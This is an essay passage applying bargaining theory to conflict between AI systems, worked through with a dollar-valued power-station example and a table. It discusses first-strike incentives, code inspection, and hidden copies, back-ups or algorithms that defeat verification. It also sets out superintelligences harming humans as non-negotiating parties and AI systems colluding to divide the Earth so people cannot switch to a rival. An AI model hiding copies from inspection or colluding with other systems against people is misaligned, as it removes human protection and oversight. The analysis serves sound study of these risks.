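Two systems of similar strength both have something to lose by fighting. Suppose systems A and B dispute a power station worth $100 million. Both expect A to have a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight, and fighting would cost each of them $10 million. A then expects to gain $50 million by fighting, and B expects to gain $30 million. Both would prefer a settlement that gives A $60 million and B $40 million. The costs of fighting create a range of settlements that both systems prefer to a fight, so more destructive weapons can make a settlement easier to find.

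A settlement exists only if the two systems' expected gains from fighting add up to no more than $100 million. The table shows how the total can exceed that.

| Situation | A's expected gain from fighting ($ million) | B's expected gain from fighting ($ million) | Can a settlement satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give A a 60% chance | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| A gives itself 80%, B gives itself 50% | 70 | 40 | No |
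| Whoever strikes first has an 80% chance | 70 | 70 | No |
| Both give A a 95% chance | 85 | −5 | Yes, but B gets at most 15 |

More intelligent systems might make fewer mistakes about who would win a conflict, but each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength. They could try to prove their claims by letting each other inspect their code and hardware. People can't let others inspect their minds this way, so machine systems might be able to reach agreements that governments can't. However, the inspector would have to know that the code it saw was the code actually running, and that the other system had no hidden copies.

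The incentive to strike first is harder to remove. In this example, neither system attacks if the first to strike has at most a 60 per cent chance of winning, because the expected gain from attacking is then no more than half the value of the power station. Back-ups in many locations help, since a surprise attack can't destroy them all. But secret back-ups make it harder to check whether a system is keeping an agreement to limit its size.

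Inspection can deter cheating without being perfect. If a system gains $20 million by cheating undetected and loses $30 million when another system catches it, cheating loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 40 per cent. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. A better algorithm is much easier to hide, and it could double a system's strength without using more electricity.

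Systems that agree about their current positions may still fight if they expect those positions to change. Suppose A is growing quickly and will have a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight next year. B could then expect at most $20 million from a settlement, while fighting now is worth $30 million to it. B therefore has a reason to attack now unless A can make a promise that will still bind it next year. Paying B $40 million today would work only if A couldn't take the money back later.

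The two systems could build a third, stronger system to enforce their agreement, but neither could be sure of controlling it, which is the problem Gans describes. Reputation is another possible source of trust. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that a superintelligence could spare humanity, using few of its resources, to show others that it doesn't betray those who helped it. Another replies that a superintelligence would regard humans as a kind of rock, incapable of negotiating. If other systems saw humans the same way, a superintelligence could harm them with little damage to its reputation.

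Both sides can keep an agreement even if it is unfair. In the table's last row, B accepts almost anything because fighting would cost it more than it could expect to win. If A could win at no cost to itself, the most B could get would fall from $15 million to $5 million. A very weak party, such as a human population facing a superintelligence, might therefore give up nearly everything without a fight.

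Peace between machine systems could also make people worse off. In Thompson's second case, people can limit what one system takes by moving to a rival, but he notes that they lose this protection if the systems collude. A treaty that divided the Earth's land between the systems and closed the borders would prevent a war, but it would also stop people from moving to a rival.
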